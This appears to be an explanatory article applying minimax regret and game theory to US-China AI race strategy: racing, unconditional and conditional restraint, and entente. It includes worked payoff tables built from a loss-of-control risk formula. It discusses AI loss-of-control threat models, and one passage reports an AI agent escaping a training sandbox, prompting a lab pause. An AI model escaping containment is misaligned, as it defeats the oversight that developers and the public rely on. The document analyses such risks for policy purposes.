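# Minimax regret tables for AI strategy: racing, restraint, conditional restraint and entente against three kinds of rival

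## The decision and the minimax regret rule

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between actions whose results depend on something the chooser does not know and cannot put odds on. The chooser works out how far each action would fall short of the best available action in each possible situation, then takes the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. The statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage developed the idea around 1950, and economists have since applied it to medical treatment and climate policy. Governments with advanced AI industries face the same kind of choice when they decide how fast to build very powerful AI, because a rival government is deciding the same thing and neither can be sure what the other will do.

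### The choice between speed and control

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe the problem as a game between two states. Each state either pauses or races towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking. Taking precautions slows development and makes a state less likely to finish first, but skipping them raises the risk that the finished system escapes human control. Each state faces three possible endings: it wins safely, its rival wins safely, or control fails and both suffer, whoever built the system. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same trade-off between speed and safety. In each round, a player who chooses the unsafe action advances 1.5 steps, while one who chooses the safe action advances 1 step and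 loses 1 point. The prize for winning the race is 100 points.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that considers loss of control bad enough does best to pause if its rival pauses, but may still do best to race if its rival races. They call this situation "Trust". Both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing alone, so what a government should do depends on what kind of rival it has. Roussel and colleagues thus dispute the view of moratorium critics that racing is better whatever the rival does, because a country that stops while the other continues falls behind. If the critics were right, uncertainty about the rival would not matter.

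The public record on that point is mixed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. On 20 November Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that China's own record of their meeting is short and adds little detail. The post also describes an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could come to threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it for the journal's own view. Meanwhile the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". All of this could fit a rival that is preparing for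 restraint, or one that talks about restraint while racing.

### Strategies, states of the world and regret

Decision theory, the study of how to choose sensibly under uncertainty, has standard terms for such cases. A *strategy* is a plan, fixed in advance, for what the chooser will do, such as racing whatever happens, or holding back for as long as the rival verifiably does the same. A *state of the world* ("state" here doesn't mean a country) is a description of whatever affects the result and is outside the chooser's knowledge and control. Here it is the rival's type, meaning its standing disposition to cooperate, to cheat when it can get away with it, or to race regardless.

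The state of the world is the rival's type rather than its next move, because the move may depend on what the chooser does. A rival willing to match restraint will hold back against one strategy and race against another, but its type is the same in both cases. Treating the type as fixed is still an idealisation. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China may not be racing now but may feel compelled to if the idea of an AI race takes hold. A strategy of racing could then create the determined rival it was meant to answer, and a table with fixed types would miss this effect.

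The *payoff* w(c, s) measures how good the result of strategy c is in state s, judged by the chooser's own values. Even within a single state, the result usually depends on chance. For example, a country racing a determined rival may win or lose, and the winner may or may not keep control of its AI. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, therefore takes the payoff in each state to be the expected value given that state. So a government that uses minimax regret doesn't need probabilities for the rival's type, but it still has to estimate the probability of losing control.

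One strategy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Decision theorists agree that a chooser should discard dominated strategies. Choosing among the rest is harder. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, acknowledges that nobody can prove one of them optimal. A chooser can only adopt a rule and defend the result as reasonable.

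*Regret* is the difference between the best payoff available in a given state and the payoff of the strategy actually chosen:

regret of c in s = [max over d of w(d, s)] − w(c, s)

Here d runs over all the available strategies, c included, so the best strategy for a state has zero regret there and no regret is ever negative. A strategy's *maximum regret* is its largest regret in any state. The minimax regret rule is then:

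choose c to minimise the maximum over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)]

Regret in this sense has little to do with feelings. Savage preferred the word "loss" because he thought "regret" was charged with emotion and likely to suggest that the chooser always finds out what he missed. But a government that held back may never learn whether its rival would have done the same.

### A two-by-two example

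Suppose a stallholder must decide in the evening what to sell the next day. Action A, ice cream, pays 10 if the sun shines and 3 if it rains. Action B, sandwiches, pays 5 in the sun and 4 in the rain. Neither action dominates, since A is better in the sun and B is better in the rain.

| | Payoff, sun | Payoff, rain | Worst payoff | Regret, sun | Regret, rain | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
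| A (ice cream) | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B (sandwiches) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each regret is the best payoff in that weather column minus the option's own payoff. In the sun the best payoff is 10, so A's regret is 0 and B's is 10 − 5 = 5. In the rain the best payoff is 4, so A's regret is 4 − 3 = 1 and B's is 0. The maximum regret is therefore 1 for A and 5 for B, so A is the minimax regret choice.

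*Maximin*, the rule that picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest, gives the opposite answer. A's worst payoff is 3 and B's is 4, so maximin picks B. Compared with A, B leaves the stallholder one point better off in the rain but five points worse off in the sun.

The older and more familiar rule is to maximise *expected value*, which is the sum of the payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state. If p is the probability of sun, A is worth 3 + 7p on average and B is worth 4 + p, so A is better whenever p is above one sixth. A stallholder should therefore sell sandwiches if they trust a forecast of a 10% chance of sun, and ice cream if they trust a forecast of 30%.

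In a table this small, minimax regret agrees with an expected-value calculation at even odds. Each action's maximum regret is the amount by which the other action beats it in one state, so comparing these amounts is the same as weighting the states equally. This equivalence does not generally hold for tables with three types of rival and several strategies.

The stallholder could also split the stall. Giving five sixths of it to ice cream and one sixth to sandwiches would lower the maximum regret to about 0.83. Manski recommends considering such diversification where a planner can divide a population between two treatments, because it limits the damage from either mistake. The equivalent for a country choosing between racing and restraint is less clear. The rival responds to the programme as a whole, so a half-speed programme is a separate strategy with its own payoffs.

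### What each rule requires

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, set the three rules side by side. In plain notation, with π(s) for the probability that the chooser gives to state s, they are:

| Rule | Choose the strategy c that | Probabilities for the states? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | maximises the sum over s of π(s) × w(c, s) | Yes |
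| Maximin | maximises the minimum over s of w(c, s) | No |
| Minimax regret | minimises the maximum over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)] | No |

Maximin and minimax regret both do without probabilities, but they require different information about the payoffs. Once the payoff table is complete, maximin uses only the order of the payoffs. Minimax regret subtracts one payoff from another, so it also requires the sizes of the gaps between them. A government that uses it has to say how much worse it is to lose a safe race than to win one, and how much worse still it is for everyone to lose control. A strategy's regret also depends on which other strategies are on the list, which critics of the rule have attacked.

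### Wald's rule and Savage's reading of it

Wald presented maximin for statistical problems in a 1950 book. Savage reviewed the book in 1951 and objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces minimax regret to that review. Savage himself gave Wald more of the credit. Wald had treated problems where the best available payoff is zero in every state as typical. In these problems, regret is the payoff with its sign changed, so maximin and minimax regret are equivalent. Savage had thought the regret version was Wald's idea until Wald told him otherwise.

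Savage thought maximin on raw payoffs untenable, and gave the example of a person who is about to climb a ladder and suspects it is defective. Throwing the ladder away and buying another costs 1 unit whether or not it is defective. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the person should throw the ladder away regardless of any tests suggesting that it is sound.

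Suppose, for illustration, that a free test of the ladder gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Someone who follows the test gets −1.45 on average if the ladder is defective and 0.9 if it is sound. Maximin still selects throwing the ladder away untested, because a certain −1 is better than −1.45. Minimax regret selects following the test, because its maximum regret is only 0.45, compared with 2 for throwing the ladder away and 9 for using it untested. This difference matters to any government considering paying to monitor a rival, because most monitoring would be pointless under a rule that disregards imperfect evidence.

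Manski still uses Savage's formula. He describes regret as how sub-optimal an action is in a given state, and maximum regret as a measure of the damage that not knowing the true state can do to a decision. He also warns that people confuse the rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases.

### When nobody can put odds on the rival

Someone with trustworthy probabilities has good reason to use them. Dominitz and Manski defend the other rules on the grounds that some people cannot form probabilities they find credible, and that decision theory should be useful to them too. Economists call this condition ambiguity or deep uncertainty. A rival's intentions in an AI race are a fair example. There have been no superintelligence races from which to estimate a frequency, and the rival has reasons to hide its plans, which its leaders may not have settled. An official who puts the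 chance of a cooperative rival at 40% can calculate an expected value, but the result is no more reliable than that estimate.

Savage, who believed in personal probabilities, still saw a use for minimax regret where they are vague. He imagined someone urging him to abandon the minimax act for another because of long experience or a broker's tip. He replied that he could lose at most a known and modest amount by his own choice, but might lose many times more by the other. This defence works only when the smallest maximum regret is low compared with what the alternatives could lose in states that common sense does not rule out. If every strategy in the table has a large maximum regret, the rule still selects one, but Savage's argument no longer supports choosing it. He was harsher in the preface to the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, where he counted minimax rules among the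 ill-founded devices of statistics.

Savage also gave the formula another reading, which suits governments fairly well. It applies to a group that must act together and whose members want the same things but disagree about the facts. Savage's example was a jury. Each member estimates how much worse every other action would be than his or her favourite. The group then picks the action whose largest loss, in any member's opinion, is smallest. In a cabinet where one minister is certain that the rival is cooperative and another is certain that it will race, the columns of the table can represent ministers instead of types of rival. If the largest loss is small, no minister has to accept a choice that he or she considers disastrous. Savage admitted that the procedure is undemocratic, since an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or ten do.

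Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio have already applied the minimax regret rule to climate policy. They treated six prominent climate models as six possible states of the world and compared policies by maximum regret, because they saw no basis for choosing one model over the rest. Dominitz and Manski now concede that there was no justification for assuming that one of the six was correct. A list of rival types has the same problem, since a real government might fit none of them. Dominitz and Manski propose multiplying the regret in each state by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how fully that state belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1, so an analyst can raise the weight on a determined rival without lowering the weight on a cooperative one.

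## Choosing the rows: four strategies and who proposes them

Each row of a regret table is a strategy, and policy positions on AI are rarely specific enough to fill one. People call for "winning", "pacing" or "guardrails" without saying what should happen if the rival does something unwelcome. An analyst turning such a position into a row has to work out what the government does first, what it watches, and what it does if it finds the rival racing.

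### Why mutual restraint cannot be a row

Many people who worry about an AI race hope for mutual restraint, in which both countries hold back until they know how to control what they are building. A government can't choose this by itself, because its rival decides whether the restraint is mutual. A "mutual restraint" row would also need a payoff against a determined racer, which by definition never holds back. If an analyst entered the payoff of a mutual pause there anyway, the row would have a good result against every rival, and it would come out best only because the analyst had assumed that every rival holds back.

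Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that limits on AI will fail unless they become a truly global agreement. He may be right, but a single government can't adopt a global agreement by itself, only a rule such as "sign, monitor the others, and leave if they cheat".

Under that rule, *conditional restraint*, the government holds back while it can verify that the rival is doing the same, and races once it finds the rival racing. Under *unconditional restraint*, it holds back hoping the rival will too, and continues to hold back whatever the rival does. The two rules lead to the same behaviour until the government catches the rival racing, except that conditional restraint requires monitoring.

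The other two rows are *racing* and *entente*. Racing means developing advanced AI at full speed and accepting extra risk whatever the rival does. In entente, a coalition of allies builds and keeps a lead over the rival, and intends to use part of that lead for safety.

| Strategy | First move | What the government watches | If it finds the rival racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Develops AI at full speed | Nothing that would change its course | Keeps racing |
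| Unconditional restraint | Holds back | Nothing that would change its course | Keeps holding back |
| Conditional restraint | Holds back | Whether the rival is really holding back | Starts racing |
| Entente | Builds a lead with its allies | The size of the lead | Protects the lead and spends part of it on safety |

### Racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, though by the definitions used here his position is closer to entente. He expected superintelligence around the end of the decade and thought it would bring a decisive military advantage, so he argued that the United States and its allies had to reach it before China. He also wanted their lead to be large enough that they could give some of it up to get safety right.

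Official American statements have been blunter. The White House plan of July 2025 set out to "achieve global dominance" in AI, according to Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025). In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the AI industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The next day President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that two weeks later he ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was leading China "by a lot" and should keep it that way.

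David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, thinks the lead is much smaller. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he estimates it at six to nine months and warns that overregulation could erase that lead. So both men want to keep going, Trump because the lead is large and Sacks because it is small. If a lead of any size is a reason for full speed, nothing the government could observe would slow it down, and its policy fits the racing row.

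Under the racing row, the United States would carry on even if China verifiably stopped. Speeches about winning rarely cover that case, and a government that would stop belongs in a different row, however warlike it sounds. Recent American conduct doesn't fit neatly into any row. Alongside the dialogue with China, the government has a voluntary safety accord with large technology companies, as IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* (2026) reports. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that Trump's "super intelligence" task force also has to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in his Cabinet. The racing row is best read as the rule that one of these factions might follow if it set policy.

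Critics of racing reply that coming first is worth little to a country that then loses control of its AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes this case in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He lists five huge problems with a race to superintelligence, including a third world war and AI systems that nobody can control. Trump answers that the people raising such fears are "bringing up things that won't happen". The two sides disagree mainly about how likely the winner of a race is to lose control, and someone who shared Trump's estimate would have much less reason to object to his strategy.

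### Unconditional restraint

This row has few outright defenders. Even the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, the best-known appeal for a pause, called for one that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers. Still, one advantage of going first is that nobody has to wait for a treaty. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on AI systems that help to build their successors, Anthropic acknowledged that a single lab could pause immediately.

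OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for training. The company said the pause came at "a real competitive cost", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The pause shows that a developer can stop without a deal. But OpenAI was responding to a specific failure, and a temporary stop by one company is much less than a national policy of holding back regardless of what China does.

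A country that has no chance of catching up has a further argument for pausing, since it can only affect how safely the leader wins. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader would lose control of its AI 15% of the time under pressure and 5% of the time without it. The trailing country could then reduce the risk by ten percentage points by dropping out. The leader may then pause as well, since it can use the extra time for safety and still finish first.

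The argument needs several things to be true at once:

- The trailing country really cannot win.
- It would rather see the leader win safely than see AI escape everyone's control. A government that regards its rival's victory as the worst possible outcome would keep racing.
- Second place is worth little. If AI improves gradually and defence is easier than attack, a second-rate superintelligence could still be very useful to its owner.
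- The leader can see that the trailing country has stopped, and is confident of staying ahead if it starts again.

Even then, the final stage of development might go too fast for the leader to stop and use its lead, or a pause of a few months might be far too short to solve the control problem. The first condition also fails when the rivals are equal. If Trump is right about the American lead, this is an argument for China to pause, and it gives the United States no reason to pause until China has.

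Fauchet states the usual objection to going first: "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." Anthropic similarly argues that a pause by one lab would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. It adds that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Both objections are strong if the rival will race regardless, but much weaker if it would gladly stop and just doesn't want to be first. Unconditional restraint is a bet that the rival is of the second kind.

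### Conditional restraint

Most recent proposals for slowing down are forms of conditional restraint, although several leave part of the rule unspecified. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Conditional restraint is meant to reduce the gain from defecting by making a rival expect its cheating to be caught and answered.

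On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories were therefore asking for the option to slow down, and a government that granted their request would still have to decide when to use it.

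The think tank IFP breaks the letter's case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the option to pace is a good way to deal with those risks. It finds empirical support for the first and says it cannot rule out the other two. It calls the word "pacing" vague and offers a more exact version, in which the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a threshold were crossed, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely or into research that makes further automation safer.

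This is a proper if-then rule, but the state of the technology triggers it. A row in the table also needs a rule for the rival's conduct, such as what the United States does if China crosses the same threshold and carries on. IFP's wider programme keeps both possibilities open. It recommends preparing verification measures through the American dialogue with China and tightening chip controls to lengthen the American lead.

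Anthropic's June report comes closer to a complete rule. It sets these conditions for a meaningful slowdown:

- Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each of them can verify that the others have actually stopped.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if the means of verification existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead.

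Under its offer, Anthropic would keep developing AI until the others stopped, whereas a government following the conditional restraint row starts by holding back. If every developer promised to stop only after the others had, none would stop. A deal with a common starting date solves this, so the row in effect assumes that such a deal, and some means of checking it, exist from the first day.

Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and security for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that there will be an agreement, though he considers the attempt worth making. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), he points out that Anthropic's discussion of the problem never mentions China. He thinks China is determined to close the gap in computing power and has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead. This is a good reason to expect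 that no agreement will start. It is a weaker objection to conditional restraint itself, which already includes racing in response if China signs and then races. The remaining damage depends on how late the government discovers that China is racing.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present these limits as a way to preserve humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

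The last of these gaps makes the proposal hard to place in the table. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it. Taken literally, that promise holds even if a rival is racing, so it would count as unconditional restraint at the final threshold. But they also want shared rules so that cautious labs are not left behind, which fits conditional restraint better. An analyst would have to choose one reading before working out the payoffs.

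The most detailed plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries scaling up slowly and safely. Kokotajlo thinks researchers could probably solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, if they had enough time. He also thinks the economy could double every year even with a slowdown, in which case restraint would cost far less than its opponents fear.

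A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A contains only half of a deal. The plan details how governments would make all use of computing power visible, and how each side could destroy the other's computing power if it accepted the loss of its own, but it has almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions. The threat of destruction matters more for the table, because a government that responds to cheating by wrecking both sides' data centres has a different strategy from one that responds by racing. The payoffs also differ, since for a while neither side would have the means to finish the race. The conditional restraint row covers Plan A's slowdown but not this way of enforcing it.

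### Entente

Amodei took up the term "entente" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then offer a widening group of countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He developed the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. He believes a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

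Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese labs from copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The paper argues that a close race makes AI less safe because it pushes companies to release models without proper precautions and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the American lead is large.

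Entente differs from racing only if the coalition gives up some speed for safety. Under Amodei's plan, qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for dangers including loss of control, and governments could block the release of those that failed. It is uncertain whether a coalition would use these powers when it mattered. Trump believes the United States has a large lead, and he has treated that lead as a reason not to slow down.

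Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the strategy in an October 2024 essay on what he called the "entente delusion". He argued that researchers are much closer to building AI that matches or exceeds people than to knowing how to control it, so a coalition that built such AI before China would only be the first to lose control of it. A defender of entente has to show that the coalition could learn to control such AI before its lead runs out.

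Anthropic argued for a democratic lead in May and for the option of a verified slowdown in June. The two positions are compatible, since a government could build a lead and then use it to bargain for mutual limits. But that combination is a fifth strategy with its own payoffs. An analyst who credits entente with the benefits of a later agreement must also include the chance that China refuses.

### Rows that distort the verdict

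"Winning the race" has the same fault as "mutual restraint", because it assumes the rival will fail. The racing row has to include the cases where the racer loses. The entente row can include a similar assumption about allies. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make essential parts of the chip supply chain. Whether their governments will join is one of the hardest questions about the strategy, so the row should not assume that they will.

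Another mistake is to enter the same strategy twice under different names. "Pacing", "a verified slowdown" and "a coordinated pause" may all be conditional restraint once somebody writes down what the government does against each rival. An exact copy does no harm, because it leaves the best payoff in every column unchanged, but giving the copies different payoffs can distort the regrets. If the best payoff in a column is 0.5 and a relabelled version of the same strategy gets 0.6, the regret of every other strategy in that column rises by 0.1, even though no new strategy has been added.

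A row can also require knowledge or power that the government doesn't have. "Race if the rival is secretly racing, and otherwise hold back" would have almost no regret against any rival and would win nearly every table, but the government doesn't know whether the rival is secretly racing, just as the stallholder in the earlier example doesn't know tomorrow's weather. Conditional restraint is the version that a government could follow, because it responds to what inspectors and intelligence agencies find. Its row therefore has to include the cost of inspections and intelligence work, and the losses when they find nothing and the rival is racing anyway.

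## Putting numbers on the outcomes

Most of the numbers in a table about racing and restraint come from four payoffs: what a country can expect if both sides hold back, if both race, if only it races, and if only its rival races. Roussel and colleagues give a formula that covers all four.

### The formula

In plain notation, a country's payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [s′ × (1 − W) − (1 − s′) × C]

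The first half covers the case where the country finishes first, and the second half covers the case where its rival does.

- P(win) and P(lose) are the chances of finishing first and second. They always add up to 1.
- s is the chance that the country keeps control of its AI if it wins, and s′ is the same chance for its rival. A country that holds back has s = 1. One that races has s = 1 − r, where r is the *loss-of-control risk*.
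- W is the *winner's advantage*. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.
- C is the *cost of loss of control*. If control fails, both countries get −C.

Roussel and colleagues let C exceed 1, so the loss from losing control can be larger than the gain from winning safely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model, which began this line of work, did not allow that.

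The calculations below use W = 0.8 and C = 2. With these values, the loser of a safe race gets 0.2, because it still benefits somewhat from its rival's AI. A loss of control is twice as far below zero as a safe win is above it. Both values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. Roussel and colleagues did not report these payoffs, which are new calculations from the published formula.

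Roussel and colleagues estimate r, the risk of catastrophe, at 15%, based on surveys of experts. They assume that a country that pauses will certainly keep control if it wins. This assumption favors restraint, since a real pause might end before anyone had solved the control problem. A pause in their model only postpones superintelligence, so if both countries hold back, one of them still builds it eventually.

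### The odds of winning

Equal rivals that make the same choice each win half the time. If only one of them races, Roussel and colleagues raise its chance of winning to:

1 / (1 + e^(−B)), where B = r / σ

B is the boost a country gets from cutting safety, and σ (sigma) controls how much that boost matters. With r = 0.15 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the racer wins about 82% of the time. The calculations below round this to 80%.

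The racer's chance of winning depends heavily on σ. Roussel and colleagues also try σ = 0.2, which would reduce that chance to 68%. One side always wins in their formula, so in practice σ measures how much luck there is in the race, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

### The four payoffs

Take a country that races while its rival holds back, with r at 15%. It wins 80% of the time. After a win it keeps control 85% of the time, which is worth 1, and loses control 15% of the time, which is worth −2. A win is therefore worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average. The other 20% of the time it loses to a careful rival that keeps control, and gets 0.2. Its payoff is:

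0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 + 0.04 = 0.48

For any r, a win is worth (1 − r) − 2r = 1 − 3r on average, and the payoff is 0.8 × (1 − 3r) + 0.04 = 0.84 − 2.4r. The same steps give the other three rows of this table.

| The country | Its rival | Wins safely | Loses safely | Control fails | Payoff at r = 15% | Payoff at any r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
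| Races | Races | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% | 0.21 | 0.60 − 2.6r |
| Races | Holds back | 68% | 20% | 12% | 0.48 | 0.84 − 2.4r |
| Holds back | Races | 20% | 68% | 12% | 0.096 | 0.36 − 1.76r |

At this level of risk, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (0.60 against 0.48) and to race if its rival races (0.21 against 0.096). This is because starting a race raises the chance of losing control from zero to 12%, while joining one raises it only from 12% to 15%, since the first racer would probably have won anyway. Joining also more than doubles the second country's own chance of a safe win, from 20% to 42.5%.

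### How the risk changes the game

Against a rival that holds back, switching from restraint to racing changes a country's payoff by (0.84 − 2.4r) − 0.60 = 0.24 − 2.4r. Against a rival that races, the change is (0.60 − 2.6r) − (0.36 − 1.76r) = 0.24 − 0.84r. Both changes equal 0.24 when r is zero, which is the 30-point increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the winner's advantage of 0.8. The first falls to zero at r = 10% and the second at r = 28.6%.

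| Loss-of-control risk | Better reply to restraint | Better reply to racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 10% | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% to 28.6% | Hold back | Race | Stag hunt |
| Above 28.6% | Hold back | Hold back | Restraint is always better |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting means racing. At r = 5%, each country gets 0.47 if both race and 0.60 if both hold back. But a country that races alone gets 0.72, and one that holds back alone gets 0.27. The dilemma disappears if r is exactly zero, because the countries then lose nothing when both race.

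In the *stag hunt*, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", each side wants to do what the other does. The game is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, but a hunter who expects to be alone should go after a rabbit. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

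When r is above 28.6%, a country should hold back even if it knows its rival is racing. The advantage is small just above that threshold. At r = 30%, a country facing a racer gets −0.168 by holding back and −0.18 by racing.

Roussel and colleagues call the low-risk situation "Preemption" and the high-risk one "Safe Harmony". They also describe a fourth, "Subversion", in which the leading country holds back and the trailing one races. This cannot happen between equal rivals, but with the same W, C and r, and σ at 0.1, their formulas produce it when the leader would win 88% of the time at equal speed. Racing against a leader that holds back would raise the trailing country's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is enough to make racing worthwhile. The leader's position is already good enough that speeding up would not be worth the added risk.

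The low, middle and high zones evidently don't depend on treating the whole race as a single choice, because they also appear in a quite different model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

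In their model, faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing. But racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. More money for safety would therefore help two rivals in a stag hunt, but it might not get them out of a race they had already started.

### RAND's model

The research organisation RAND has published a simpler model that gives the same lower boundary. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between "baseline" development and an "accelerated" kind that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The model has four quantities:

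- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country.
- x is the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one. It is always below one half.
- c is the expected cost of catastrophe. Both countries pay it if either of them accelerates.

Setting A = 1, B = 0.2 and x = 0.2 matches the values used above. The payoffs are then:

| The country | Its rival | Payoff |
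|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.6 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.6 − c |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 0.84 − c |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 0.36 − c |

Abraham and colleagues compare (0.5 − x)(A − B) with c to find out which game the countries are in. The first bracket is how much a country improves its chance of coming first by accelerating against a baseline rival, and the second is how much better it is to come first than second. Their product, here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, is the expected reward for breaking mutual restraint. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller than this, and what they call a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt, if c is larger. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, the cost of racing against a restrained rival is 2.4r, which exceeds 0.24 when r exceeds 10%.

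RAND's model has no upper boundary because both countries bear the same c whether one accelerates or both do. If a rival is accelerating, joining in is better by 0.24 however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. Two do create more risk in Roussel and colleagues' formula, where the risk is 15% with two racers and 12% with one.

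They also study a race that lasts many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. In one version, both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The country that accelerates first has better odds for a single round, but the race it starts lasts until somebody builds AGI. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and that, until it arrives, both countries earn the same amount whatever they do. Restraint then holds if c is above 0.024, a tenth of the figure for a single choice.

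This result probably makes restraint look better than it is. A cheater in the model loses its advantage as soon as the other side responds, because no lead carries over from one round to the next. In reality, a country that had raced in secret for a year would still be a year ahead when its rival found out.

### The dispute over which game it is

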